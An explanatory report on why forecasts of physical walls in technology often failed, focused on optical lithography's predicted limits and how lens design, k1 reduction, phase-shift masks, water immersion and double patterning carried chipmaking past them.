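# Predicted physical walls in technology, and why many of them fell

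## What does a forecast of a physical wall claim?

In technological forecasting, a physical wall is a level of performance that a forecaster says physics will prevent a technology from passing. Engineers have predicted walls for how fine a line light can print on a silicon chip, the number of bits that fit on a magnetic disk, the data rate of a glass fibre and the speed of aircraft. The physics in these forecasts was usually sound. Many of the technologies kept improving anyway, some for decades, though a few did stop.

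### What improves, and how fast

Chips, disks and optical fibres are each measured differently. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries electronic components, mostly transistors (tiny switches), and the wires between them. Chip makers track the half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating lines on the chip. It is the usual measure of the finest detail they can print, so smaller is better. Disk makers track areal density, the number of bits stored per square inch of disk surface. Optical fibres, thin strands of glass that carry data as light, are measured by how many bits they carry per second.

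Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, first described the trend in 1965. It records what the industry has achieved, and no physical principle guarantees it. To fit twice as many components into the same area, chipmakers have to shrink the width of each one by a factor of √2, to about 71% of what it was. After ten years, the same area holds 32 times as many components, and the lines are nearly six times finer. A line can't be narrower than an atom, so the trend has to end eventually.

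### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast of a physical wall includes a law of physics, assumed values for the design, an assumed need of the user, and a date. A forecast from around 1980 about optical lithography has all four, with numbers. In optical lithography, chipmakers print a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called the resist. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed what the industry's experts then believed.

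- The law was the Rayleigh formula, under which the smallest printable feature equals k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k1 stands for everything else, such as the mask, the resist and the control of the process.
- For the design, experts assumed a numerical aperture of about 0.167, a k1 of about 1.0 and no usable wavelength shorter than about 240 nanometres. That gives 1.0 × 0.240 ÷ 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.
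- The user's need concerned focus. Chipmakers wanted the image to stay sharp over a depth about three times the size of the smallest feature, as a margin of error, and a wider lens would have broken that ratio.
- As for the date, experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to replace optical ones before the end of the decade.

The laws of optics were the only fixed part of this forecast. Lenses, resists and factory practice changed, which allowed optical lithography to get below 1.44 micrometres.

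Forecasters usually get the date by dividing the distance to the wall by the current rate of progress. Suppose the half-pitch shrinks by √2 every two years and the wall lies at a quarter of today's value. Four steps remain, so the wall is eight years away. If the wall really lies at an eighth of today's value, the forecaster is wrong about the physics by a factor of two but about the date by only four years. A forecast can also get the level exactly right and miss the date badly because progress slowed. In 1994 Henderson did the same kind of calculation with the limit that experts by then favoured, about 0.20 micrometres, and got three to four years.

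### Hard limits, conditional limits and circumvention

A hard limit follows from a law of nature and holds for any design. For example, no signal travels faster than light, whether through copper, glass or anything that might replace them. A conditional limit follows from a law of nature plus assumptions about design, materials or users' needs. The 1980 limit of 1.44 micrometres was conditional, because its formula gives no number without an assumed lens and factory.

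Circumvention means passing a predicted wall by changing one of the assumptions behind it, without breaking any physical law. Steelmaking is an old example of the same logic, although the obstacle there was familiar and nobody had to forecast it. According to Ayres (1987) in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, smelting ore into brittle pig iron takes about 1,100°C, which furnaces had reached since the late Middle Ages, but turning pig iron into steel by the ton takes more than 1,540°C. Until the 1850s, steelmakers could reach that temperature only with small quantities of metal. Then Henry Bessemer blew air through the molten pig iron. The oxygen burned off the carbon he wanted to remove anyway, and the heat from that burning raised the metal past 1,540°C. Steel still needed the same temperature, but Bessemer had dropped the assumption that the heat must come from a fire outside the metal.

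People easily confuse the two kinds of limit, because when an assumption has held for years they stop noticing that it is an assumption. An engineer who has worked with one type of lens for a decade tends to regard its numerical aperture as a fact about lenses in general. Henderson thinks this happened across the whole lithography industry, whose members mistook current performance for an absolute limit.

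### The S-curve and where its ceiling comes from

Many wall forecasts draw on a general picture of how technologies age. The curve of performance against engineering effort is often S-shaped. Performance improves slowly while people learn, then quickly, then hardly at all. Ayres explains this shape by falling returns to research. A breakthrough opens a new area, the first researchers in it find the best ideas, and each later gain takes more effort, until the field reaches the next barrier.

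Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give an example from chemistry, the manufacture of phthalic anhydride from naphthalene. Scientists at several companies spent about 100 man-years on the process between 1940 and 1958, and performance rose steadily. Another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 brought little improvement, and eventually progress stopped.

Ayres's own figures, from a study of oil refining, only partly fit the model. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The three major processes that followed, introduced in 1922, 1936 and 1942, cost about $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved on their predecessors by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%. Ayres reads this as a dramatic rise in the cost of each improvement, but most of the rise came in the jump after the first process. Each percentage point of improvement cost roughly $0.3 million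 in both 1922 and 1936, so returns hardly fell between those years. The cost per point then rose to about $0.6 million in 1942, and Ayres reports no further gain in performance after that, which does fit the model.

Forecasters cannot find the ceiling of an S-curve from early data alone. A common formula for the S-curve is the logistic curve, P = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and r the rate of growth. Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly exponential growth, L × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). L and m affect it only through the product L × e^(−rm), so early data fit a low ceiling with an early midpoint as well as they fit a high ceiling with a late one. Forecasters can tell these apart only once growth has fallen noticeably below exponential, and by then the forecast is much less useful.

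Physics might supply L from outside the data. Richard Foster, a management consultant, argued along these lines in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), in a chapter that a reading list on MIT OpenCourseWare gives as "The S-curve: A new forecasting tool". His best-known illustration is the sailing ship. Foster held that however much shipbuilders refine the design, sails can turn wind power into motion only so efficiently, which limits how fast such ships will ever go. According to slides from the University of Tokyo, his example was the *Thomas W. Lawson*, a seven-masted schooner that sank off the Scilly Isles.

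The example is weaker than it looks because, although the power in the wind is given, the speed a sailor gets from it depends on the drag of the hull and the weight on board. Racing yachts that rise out of the water on hydrofoils now sail faster than the wind. A shipowner delivering coal in 1900 had no use for such a craft, so Foster's limit held for that owner, but it depended on using a cargo hull to carry bulk freight.

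### Presumptive anomalies

Edward Constant, a historian of technology, described a different way of interpreting a physical limit in his 1980 book on the origins of the turbojet. Engineers face what he called a "presumptive anomaly" when the existing technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail, or do badly, under conditions nobody has yet reached. The performance record shows no slowdown at that point, so an S-curve fitted to it would not predict the problem.

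Constant's case was the piston aero engine. Arthur (2007) summarises the reasoning in *The structure of invention*. In the 1920s aircraft designers realised that planes could fly faster at high altitudes, where the thinner air causes less drag. But at those heights a piston engine had trouble drawing in enough oxygen to burn its fuel, even with a supercharger (a pump that forces extra air into the cylinders). The propeller also had less air to push against, and at higher speeds it would lose efficiency sharply as its tips approached the speed of sound.

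This forecast includes a law, a design and a need (faster flight), but no date. The lack of a date made it harder to refute, but an inventor could still use it. In Britain, Frank Whittle turned it into a specification for a light, efficient power unit that could work in thin air and, if possible, without a propeller. According to Arthur, Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan driven by a piston engine. He then thought of replacing that piston engine with a turbine, which gave him the turbojet. Hans von Ohain reached the same principle in Germany.

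The piston engine could be improved further than the bare argument suggested. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* recounts how American engineers used the hot exhaust to spin a turbine that pumped extra air into the cylinders. This turbocharger eventually let piston-engined warplanes fly faster and higher than any had before. Britain and Germany had nothing like it and looked for another kind of engine, so the American lead nearly became a handicap. Getting around a limit can keep a country or company working on the old technology for too long.

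The presumptive anomaly was largely right about the piston engine and propeller, but it was not a wall for aircraft. In Arthur's terms, a technology serves a purpose by means of some principle, and a radically new technology serves the old purpose by a new principle. A limit on the principle (pistons turning a propeller) implies little about a limit on the purpose (flying fast), and people who argue over whether a wall "fell" are often talking about different limits.

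### How far to trust a ceiling

Henderson concluded from her study of lithography that a forecast based on a technology's internal logic is likely to mislead, because the technology's limits also depend on components, users and neighbouring technologies. Three years later, in *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments*, Henderson (1997) took the milder view that the technology life cycle is useful for describing the past but dangerous when applied uncritically to the future.

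Henderson also cites other people's evidence. Home iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators came on the market, and gas lighting improved so much in competition with the electric lamp that it almost bankrupted Edison's young company. Economists call such late spurts the "sailing ship effect", although historians who checked the shipbuilding record have not been able to confirm that it happened to sailing ships. Henderson also reports Clayton Christensen's finding that disk drive makers who believed a component was near its limit moved their money to a rival technology. The component then stopped improving for them, so its flat curve was evidence about their budgets as much as about physics.

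Ayres would disagree with part of this. He holds that barriers are inherent in the laws of nature and the properties of matter, that technically sophisticated people can foresee many of them, and that only the timing is really hard to predict. He also thinks experts are far more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and writes that a problem "just occasionally" turns out easier than they think. His main example of a hidden obstacle is fusion power. Scientists expected a controlled reactor soon after the hydrogen bomb, then found instabilities in the hot gas that nobody had known about. His evidence is a list of cases, so it cannot show how often each error occurs, but it is a fair reason not to collect only the walls that fell.

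Ayres's 1987 list includes the old prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess players. He noted that progress had slowed and that nobody was still saying when it would happen. A computer beat the world champion in 1997.

### Four outcomes

When the forecast date arrives, one of four things has happened, and the phrase "the wall fell" blurs them.

The technology may have passed the predicted level at the old pace. This is the plain failure of a forecast.

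A technology may have passed the predicted limit, but at a slower pace than before. The forecaster then had the wrong number but was right to expect trouble. The slowdown matters a great deal to anyone who had planned on the earlier trend, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every four years grows less than sixfold.

Engineers may instead have left the limit in place and improved something else that users cared about. When chip clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising, chipmakers put more processors on each chip.

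Finally, the technology may not have passed the level at all, as with naphthalene.

The same history can fall under two of these headings, depending on the quantity measured. The wall held for clock speed, but engineers found a way around it for computing power per chip. The answer can also depend on price. Military pilots broke the sound barrier in the 1940s and now routinely fly faster than sound, but airliners today still fly below that speed. The power an aircraft needs climbs steeply near the speed of sound, and Ayres notes that Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its subsonic rivals and ran at a loss despite premium fares and heavy subsidy.

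## Why was optical lithography expected to end in the 1980s?

Around 1980, light was forecast to be unable to print lines finer than 1.44 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). That forecast was based on the lenses and manufacturing practices of the time. By 1994, factories were using light to print lines well under one micrometre wide.

### How light prints a circuit

A chipmaker builds many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer of the circuit, a machine called an aligner shines light through a mask onto the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The chipmaker strips away the exposed resist, and what remains shields the silicon underneath during the next step. The cycle may repeat up to twenty times for one chip, and each layer has to line up with the one below.

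The first aligners pressed the mask against the wafer. Herriott (1983), in *The Development of Device Lithography*, recalled that this damaged masks so badly that, in critical work, each copy of a mask might last for only ten wafers. Leaving a gap of about 10 micrometres protected the mask but let the light spread, which blurred the image. In 1973 Herriott's employer, the American optics company Perkin-Elmer, found a better method with its Micralign machine, which used curved mirrors to project an image of the mask. The image was sharp only along a narrow arc, so the machine moved the mask and wafer together past the arc, exposing the whole wafer in one sweep. These mirror aligners dominated the industry until about 1980.

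### The formulas for resolution and depth of focus

Two formulas govern a projected image. One is the Rayleigh formula for the smallest printable feature:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

The other gives the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can lie above or below the ideal plane before the image blurs:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength ÷ NA²

Here k2 is a constant of about 0.5. Depth of focus matters because a wafer is never perfectly flat, especially after several layers of circuitry. Halving the wavelength halves both the finest line width and the depth of focus. Doubling the numerical aperture also halves the finest line width, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter.

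The forecasters assumed a k1 of 1.0 and an NA of 0.167. With those values, the 436-nanometre light used in aligners at the time gave a finest line of 0.436 ÷ 0.167, or 2.6 micrometres. The forecast of 1.44 micrometres assumed 240-nanometre light, which Henderson mistakenly calls the "i-line". The i-line of a mercury lamp is at 365 nanometres, which would give a finest line of 2.2 micrometres.

The figure of 0.167 can be derived from the users' demand that depth of focus be three times the resolution. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

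depth of focus ÷ resolution = k2 ÷ (k1 × NA)

The wavelength cancels when depth of focus is divided by feature size. With k1 at 1.0, k2 at 0.5 and a minimum ratio of 3, the highest allowable NA is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. A lens with a higher NA would fall below that ratio at any wavelength. Shorter wavelengths therefore seemed to be the only way to print smaller features, and X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths than light.

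Mirror aligners had almost the same numerical aperture (NA) limit, but for a different reason. Henderson reports that engineers found it very difficult to build them with an NA above 0.167, and Lin, in *Marching of the microlithography horses*, puts the ceiling at 0.18. Because two unrelated arguments led to nearly the same limit, it probably looked firmer than it was.

Lin, a lithographer at the chipmaker TSMC, puts the limit about a quarter lower than Henderson's reconstruction does, mostly because he uses a different k1. He says that satisfactory printing in the 1980s needed a k1 of at least 0.8, which with mirror optics meant a smallest feature of 1.6 micrometres at a wavelength of 365 nanometres and 1.1 at 254. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, speaking in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, recalled engineers predicting that optics would give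 out at about 1 micrometre. According to Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*, X-ray researchers expected the same limit when they began. The forecasts ranged from 1 to about 1.5 micrometres.

### How the assumptions gave way

The mirror aligner had a low NA because it printed a whole wafer in one sweep. Herriott estimated that the best conventional lens could resolve about 100 million points, enough for one chip but not for a wafer. A Micralign image with 2-micrometre detail across a 4-inch wafer contained 25 times as many. A machine called a stepper can use a lens with a much higher NA because it exposes one small field at a time, shifting the wafer between exposures. Steppers use refractive lenses, which bend light through glass instead of reflecting it.

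According to Lin, Canon introduced an early stepper in 1973 and another in 1975 with an NA of 0.31 over a field 10 millimetres square. With that NA and k1 still at 1.0, the forecasters' formula gives a resolution of 1.4 micrometres for the 436-nanometre light that factories already used. So a lens that could in principle reach the predicted limit existed two years before the confident forecasts began, although it would have broken the focus rule, with a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 3. Henderson dates the first refractive machines to 1978 and their general acceptance to 1980, and may not have counted Canon's early models.

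In the early 1980s Nikon and Canon entered the industry in earnest, with long experience in optics, and made advances in lens design that took some years to reach their Western rivals. NA rose to about 0.43. That brings the limit down to 1.0 micrometre at 436 nanometres and 0.56 at 240. (Henderson's text has 0.9 and 0.5, which fit a slightly wider lens.)

Such lenses were of little use to a chipmaker who insisted on the 3:1 rule. But chipmakers put increasing effort into managing focus, and by the early 1990s the leading factories worked with a ratio of about 1:1. By the same formula, NA can then rise to 0.5 (0.5 ÷ 1), which lowers the limit at 240 nanometres to 0.48 micrometres.

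Chipmakers were also lowering k1 by using better resists, controlling their processes more closely and aligning the layers more precisely. The value reached about 0.8 on production lines and 0.5 in laboratories. The table shows the limit, in micrometres, after each change.

| Assumptions | NA | k1 | 436 nm | 365 nm | 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
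| Refractive lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Users accept a 1:1 focus ratio | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| k1 in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| k1 in the laboratory | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Each column improves sixfold from top to bottom. Wider lenses, and users' ability to work with them, account for a factor of three, and k1 accounts for the remaining factor of two. Shorter wavelengths, the one route the forecasters had left open, contributed nothing to this improvement, though factories also adopted them and introduced ultraviolet lasers from about 1989.

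### Henderson's evidence and the moving forecast

Henderson collected her data for a doctoral thesis on why established aligner makers failed, not to study forecasts. She gathered research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 she also interviewed more than a hundred people, trying to reach the senior design engineer on each project and a senior marketing executive at each firm. She then wrote a history of each company and of the technology, and asked people who knew the events to correct them.

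The interview evidence is unusually thorough for industrial history, but its weakness here is that the interviews took place about ten years after the first forecasts, when everyone knew the forecasts had failed. Publications from the time support it, though. Trade magazines ran headlines such as "Electron Beam - Now a Practical LSI Production Tool" in 1977 and "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir" in 1982. Herriott wrote in 1983 that people had assumed since the early 1970s that optical systems were at their limit and would be replaced within a few years. He thought they had also misidentified the bottleneck, which in practice was aligning layers and keeping line widths consistent. Herriott's company sold optical aligners, so he had an interest in defending them, but he was right that optical lithography would last longer than people had assumed.

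Henderson charts the successive predicted limits against the finest features that machines printed. As performance approached each limit, experts predicted a lower one. Such predictions began before the first forecast she charts. Lin quotes Herriott saying in 1975 that diffraction (the spreading of light as it passes an edge) generally limited optical techniques to lines wider than 5 micrometres in practical production. Lin supposes that Herriott meant printing across a gap, without a lens. The same issue of the journal carried a report of 0.5-micrometre features printed with 250-nanometre light.

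After the forecasts of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, the predicted limit kept falling. In 1991 Physics Today put the diffraction limit for the new ultraviolet sources at about 0.4 micrometres and suggested that improved masks might take optical lithography below 0.25 micrometres. When Henderson wrote in 1994, the current estimate was 0.2 micrometres.

Optimists also underestimated optical lithography. In 1987, when the best factories printed a half-pitch of 0.75 micrometres, Lin wrote that 0.18 was "not impossible". He later called this forecast very aggressive for its time but still too pessimistic, because he had not foreseen that chipmakers would learn to polish each layer flat, which let them work with a much shallower depth of focus.

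### What happened to the successors

Electron beams had the resolution from the start, but they were too slow. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, recalls lines narrower than 100 nanometres in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. Optical aligners at the end of that decade printed images of 10 to 15 micrometres, a thousand times coarser. But an electron beam writes a pattern spot by spot, and halving the spot's width quadruples the number of spots. Engineers can't simply turn up the current, because electrons repel each other. Herriott's figures for 1983 are about six wafers an hour for electron beams at 1-micrometre features, 30 to 40 for a stepper and 100 for the newest mirror aligner.

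Chipmakers kept electron beams, the expected successor to optical lithography, for prototypes and for devices valuable enough to justify the slow exposure. They also used electron beams to write masks, since one slow exposure could serve for thousands of wafers, and this helped to keep optical lithography in use.

X-ray lithography got much more money. The X-rays usually came from a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons so that they give off X-rays. Henderson reports that IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. IBM estimated in Physics Today that about $100 million of its spending went on a facility at East Fishkill, New York, with a synchrotron from the British firm Oxford Instruments. In Japan, thirteen companies formed a consortium called SORTEC, and the government paid $70 million of its $100 million budget. By 1991 Japan had six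 rings running that were dedicated to lithography. The US Defense Department was paying $32.5 million towards another, at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

In 1989 IBM showed that X-ray lithography worked by making a functioning circuit with 0.5-micrometre features, using X-rays for all ten exposures. Lesoine and Leavey, two engineers at IBM's X-ray facility, reported in *IBM advanced lithography facility* (1998) that the synchrotron that produced the X-rays was available about 99% of the time, that a technician could learn to store a beam in two weeks, and that they had printed lines of 100 and even 70 nanometres. They called X-rays "the most likely successor to conventional optical lithography".

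The mask was a lasting problem for X-ray lithography. Nobody had a lens for X-rays of about 1 nanometre, so the machine cast a shadow of the mask directly onto the wafer, across a gap of 10 to 50 micrometres. The mask had to be the same size as the finished circuit, whereas a stepper's mask was typically five times larger and the lens shrank any errors along with the pattern. Lin calculates that, all else equal, the total error in line width is 1.89 times as large in a same-size system as in one that reduces fourfold. Ordinary masks were also transparent to X-rays, so they were replaced with membranes a few micrometres thick that carried a pattern in gold or another metal, and these distorted. A particle taller than the gap could wreck a membrane, and Lesoine and Leavey found particles standing as much as 30 micrometres above the surface.

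X-ray engineers might have solved these problems if optical lithography had not kept improving. Their first aligners aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, enough to replace the optical machines people expected. By 1994, Henderson notes, a competitive X-ray machine needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres. Lesoine and Leavey describe X-ray test chips for a future memory with features of 0.175 micrometres. About 99% of the memory cells in the test arrays worked, but the optical batches IBM ran in parallel did about as well, so a factory manager had little reason to buy a synchrotron.

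In a conference talk reported by SemiWiki, industry veteran William Siegle blamed the failure of X-ray lithography on the synchrotron, the same-size membrane mask and, above all, the false assumption that optics would never get below 0.25 micrometres. That assumption seems to me enough to explain the failure, since the industry could have tolerated the other two problems if X-rays had been the only way to make smaller features. Ayres's view that experts are usually too optimistic fits their forecasts for X-rays well, but not their forecasts for optical lithography, which were too pessimistic.

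Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than the one it displaces. Electron beams met that standard in the 1960s if only resolution counts, so "better" has to include speed and cost, as Pease partly concedes. For the same reason, he called continued work on 13-nanometre X-rays irrational. Chipmakers now print their finest layers with this radiation, now called extreme ultraviolet, using mirrors that shrink the image of a larger mask. Shadow printing may also get another trial. TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* describes a start-up, Substrate, that is building an X-ray source around a particle accelerator.

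### Was the formula ever wrong?

Canon's 1975 lens already contradicted the forecast, which is good evidence for Henderson's view that the predicted limits rested partly on unexamined beliefs. But she also reports that experts considered optics a mature science and knew exactly how much a wider lens would reduce depth of focus, so they seem to have examined those beliefs and still got them wrong.

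The formula held throughout. Its three terms were the things engineers could improve, and every gain in the table above came through them. But Lin defines k1 as the line width times NA divided by the wavelength, so with k1 left free, the formula fits any line a factory prints. It became a forecast only when somebody set k1 at 1.0, a value that described how well factories ran in the 1970s. Ronald Goossens puts k1 for the most critical layers today below 0.30.

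Optics does limit how fine a pattern can be printed. In air no lens can have an NA above 1, and for dense lines printed in a single exposure k1 cannot go below 0.25. For light of 240 nanometres, that puts the limit at 60 nanometres, 24 times finer than the 1.44 micrometres of the forecast. Henderson writes that the limits of optical lithography were "not exogenously determined". That is true of the 1.44 micrometres, which was a conditional limit in this report's terms, but not of the 60 nanometres, which is a hard limit for that light and that way of printing.

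Her stronger point is that if X-rays had arrived on time, historians could have concluded that wavelengths shrank until optics reached its limit, as the Rayleigh formula implied, and nobody would have learned that the lenses could still improve by a factor of three. Belief in a wall could have brought this about by drawing money away from optics, as happened with the disk drive components that Christensen studied. IBM did spend over a billion dollars on X-rays. But the Japanese lens makers kept investing in optics, and chipmakers, according to Physics Today, wanted to keep the equipment and methods they had already paid for.

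Similar predictions continued into the 1990s. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) told an audience of lithographers that he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micrometre, but thought that this time there were fundamental problems with materials, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths needed for finer lines. About six years later, Doering reported that the industry was still using light to print features, which had shrunk to about 0.1 micrometres.

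## How did chipmakers print features smaller than the wavelength of light?

Around 2001 chipmakers were printing features of about 100 nanometres with light that had a wavelength of 248 nanometres. This was possible because, under the Rayleigh formula, the smallest feature depends on the numerical aperture (NA) and a process-dependent factor, k1, as well as on the wavelength. Mordechai Rothschild of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in Optics & Photonics News that, in the two decades to 2010, NA rose from 0.5 to 1.35, k1 fell from 0.7 to 0.27, and the wavelength fell from 365 to 193 nanometres. Together these changes made the smallest feature about 13 times finer. NA contributed a factor of about 2.7, k1 about 2.6, and the wavelength only 1.9.

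### How a phase-shift mask works

An ordinary mask is a quartz plate with a metal film that blocks light wherever the film remains. In 1982 Marc Levenson and two colleagues at IBM described a mask that also shifts the light's phase, the wave's position in its cycle of crests and troughs. A mask may have two narrow openings side by side, with a strip between them that should stay dark.

1. Light spreads as it leaves each opening, so some of it from both openings reaches the strip.
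2. With an ordinary mask, the two waves reach the middle of the strip in step, crest on crest. If each has a height of 0.5 there, they add up to 1.0.
3. The resist responds to the light's intensity, which is the square of the wave's height. That is also 1.0, about as bright as the openings themselves, so the two openings print as one blob.
4. To make a phase-shift mask, the mask maker etches away some quartz in one of the two openings. Light travels faster through air than through quartz, so the wave from the etched opening comes out ahead of its neighbour. With 193-nanometre light, an etch about 170 nanometres deep puts it ahead by half a wavelength.
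5. Crests from one opening now meet troughs from the other. The heights add up to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the middle of the strip stays dark.

Designers could not use this everywhere, because neighbouring openings need opposite phases, and if three openings all lie next to one another, two of them must share a phase. Many factories used a weaker version, in which the blocking film lets a few per cent of the light through with its phase reversed. This sharpens the edges of any pattern and avoids the conflict.

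The journalist Hank Hogan reported that Mike Fritze, also at Lincoln Laboratory, had printed a line 9 nanometres wide in 2001 with 248-nanometre light. That is less than a twenty-fifth of the wavelength, but the line was isolated, and engineers can make an isolated line extremely thin by etching the resist after exposure. Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hogan that the Rayleigh formula limits how densely lines can be packed, and that people had misread it as a limit on the width of a line. Chips need dense lines, so this limit still mattered a great deal.

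### Why k1 cannot fall below 0.25

A dense set of lines on a mask splits light into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams out at wider angles. The lens has to bring at least two of these beams together on the wafer, because one beam alone lights the resist evenly. Where two beams cross, they interfere and make bright and dark stripes. The distance from one bright stripe to the next, called the pitch, is

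pitch = wavelength ÷ difference between the sines of the two beams' angles

In air, NA is the sine of the widest angle from which the lens can send light to the wafer. Two beams from opposite edges of the lens therefore have sines of +NA and −NA, which differ by 2 × NA. No pair of beams can differ by more. The finest pitch is then wavelength ÷ (2 × NA), and the finest half-pitch is

half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA

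This limit is the Rayleigh formula with k1 set to 0.25. No mask, resist or factory practice can print denser lines in one exposure, because the lens cannot collect light from a wider angle.

When light falls straight onto an ordinary mask, k1 can't go below 0.5. The central beam goes through the middle of the lens and the next beam can be no further out than the edge, so the sines of their angles differ by at most NA. Off-axis illumination tilts the incoming light so that the central beam passes through one edge of the lens and a side beam through the opposite edge. A phase-shift mask makes light from neighbouring openings cancel in the straight-ahead direction, which leaves two side beams that can use opposite edges. Either method can bring k1 down to 0.25 in principle, but combining them can't bring it any lower.

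Optical proximity correction helps factories get close to the floor with real circuits, which contain corners and line ends as well as stripes. The lens loses the finest detail, so corners come out rounded and lines come out short. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask, for example by adding small blocks at the corners. They also put bars too thin to print beside isolated lines, so that those lines behave more like dense ones. In *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit*, the consultant Resor (2002) described masks full of structures smaller than the lens could resolve. He also showed dense 90-nanometre lines made with 193-nanometre light at an NA of 0.75, a k1 of 0.35.

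With 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, the smallest resolvable size is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Rothschild reported in 2010 that the best machines resolved 38 nanometres, so lowering k1 further could gain only about 2 nanometres.

### How water replaced the 157-nanometre laser

An NA of 1.35 is impossible in air, where NA equals the sine of an angle and so can't exceed 1, and in practice lens makers stopped at about 0.93. In the early 2000s most of the industry therefore planned to shorten the wavelength again, from 193 to 157 nanometres.

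Forecasts had already shifted several times. According to Resor, the roadmap of about 1998 had optical lithography dying after two more generations, with X-rays, electrons, ions or extreme ultraviolet light taking over at 100 nanometres. International Sematech, a research consortium of chipmakers, then thought 157-nanometre light could not be made to work. By 2002 Resor considered it the most likely way to print the 45-nanometre generation, which he expected in 2007. (A generation, or node, took its name from its half-pitch.)

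Others doubted that optical lithography would get that far. Rothschild quotes an unnamed expert who wrote in early 2002 that "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced", the 45-nanometre generation would need a different technology, such as extreme ultraviolet or electron projection. This forecast was better than most because it included the condition under which it would fail, and the invention that met that condition was already under discussion.

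The 157-nanometre machines faced several technical problems. Resor says the early resists were as opaque as aluminium at that wavelength, though chemists had made rapid progress since. The lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, a crystal that bends light differently depending on the light's polarisation, and this effect was about four times as strong as at 193 nanometres. Nobody had a durable pellicle, a transparent film held a few millimetres above the mask. Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* explains that dust landing on the pellicle is too far out of focus to print. DuPont's films for 157 nanometres darkened after several wafers, and Resor reports that they needed to last a hundred times longer.

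In July 2002 Burn Lin of TSMC spoke at a Sematech workshop on 157-nanometre lithography. According to The Fab's *Lithography Wars*, an unsigned online history, he called the plan a fantasy and proposed putting water between the lens and the wafer. Lin had described the idea in print in the 1980s, and microscope makers had used immersion oil for more than a century. Resor's detailed survey of the options, published the month before the talk, did not mention immersion.

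Water helps because it slows light, which shortens the wavelength. Its refractive index for 193-nanometre light is 1.44, so the wavelength in water is 134 nanometres, shorter than the 157 the industry was struggling to reach in air. The NA is the refractive index times the sine of the angle, so water raises its maximum from 1 to 1.44. An NA of 1.35 needs rays arriving at about 70 degrees from the vertical. Immersion also keeps the image sharp over a depth at least 1.44 times as great for the same printed pitch, because the rays meet at a narrower angle in water than in air.

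The table gives the k1 = 0.25 floor for these machines and for the extreme ultraviolet ones that came later.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Finest half-pitch in one exposure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm in air | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| 157 nm in air, as planned | 157 | 0.93 | 42 |
| 193 nm in water | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 |
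| Proposed "hyper-NA" EUV | 13.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 |

Chipmakers changed plans quickly. According to The Fab, Intel publicly dropped 157-nanometre light in May 2003, and the Dutch machine maker ASML announced its first immersion machine for production that December. By the end of 2004, TSMC and IBM had each made working chips with one layer printed through water. Nikon kept investing in 157-nanometre light longer and lost its lead to ASML. The 45-nanometre generation arrived on schedule. Intel reached it in 2007 without immersion, using ordinary 193-nanometre machines and exposing its most critical layers twice, while other chipmakers used immersion.

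Engineers hoped to improve resolution again by replacing the water with a liquid of higher refractive index. Rothschild writes that this looked feasible until late 2008, but chemists found no transparent liquid with an index above about 1.65, which would have improved resolution by at most 15%. The industry judged the gain too small to justify the cost. He concluded that the next step is rarely a repeat of the last one, since shortening the wavelength had worked from 248 to 193 nanometres but failed at 157.

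### Splitting one layer into several

The 36-nanometre limit applies to a single exposure, but a chipmaker can build a layer from more than one. Exposing the same resist twice, with the second set of lines shifted into the gaps of the first, does not work by itself. Near the limit, the brightness of each set of lines follows a smooth wave, 1 + cos x for the first and 1 − cos x for the second. A resist that adds up the light receives a total of 2 everywhere and records no lines.

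Chipmakers get around this by developing the resist after the first exposure and etching the pattern into a harder layer underneath. They then put on fresh resist and expose the second pattern in the gaps. Two sets of lines, each with a half-pitch of 36 nanometres, together make one set with a half-pitch of 18. The two exposures have to line up very closely, because any offset makes some gaps wider than others.

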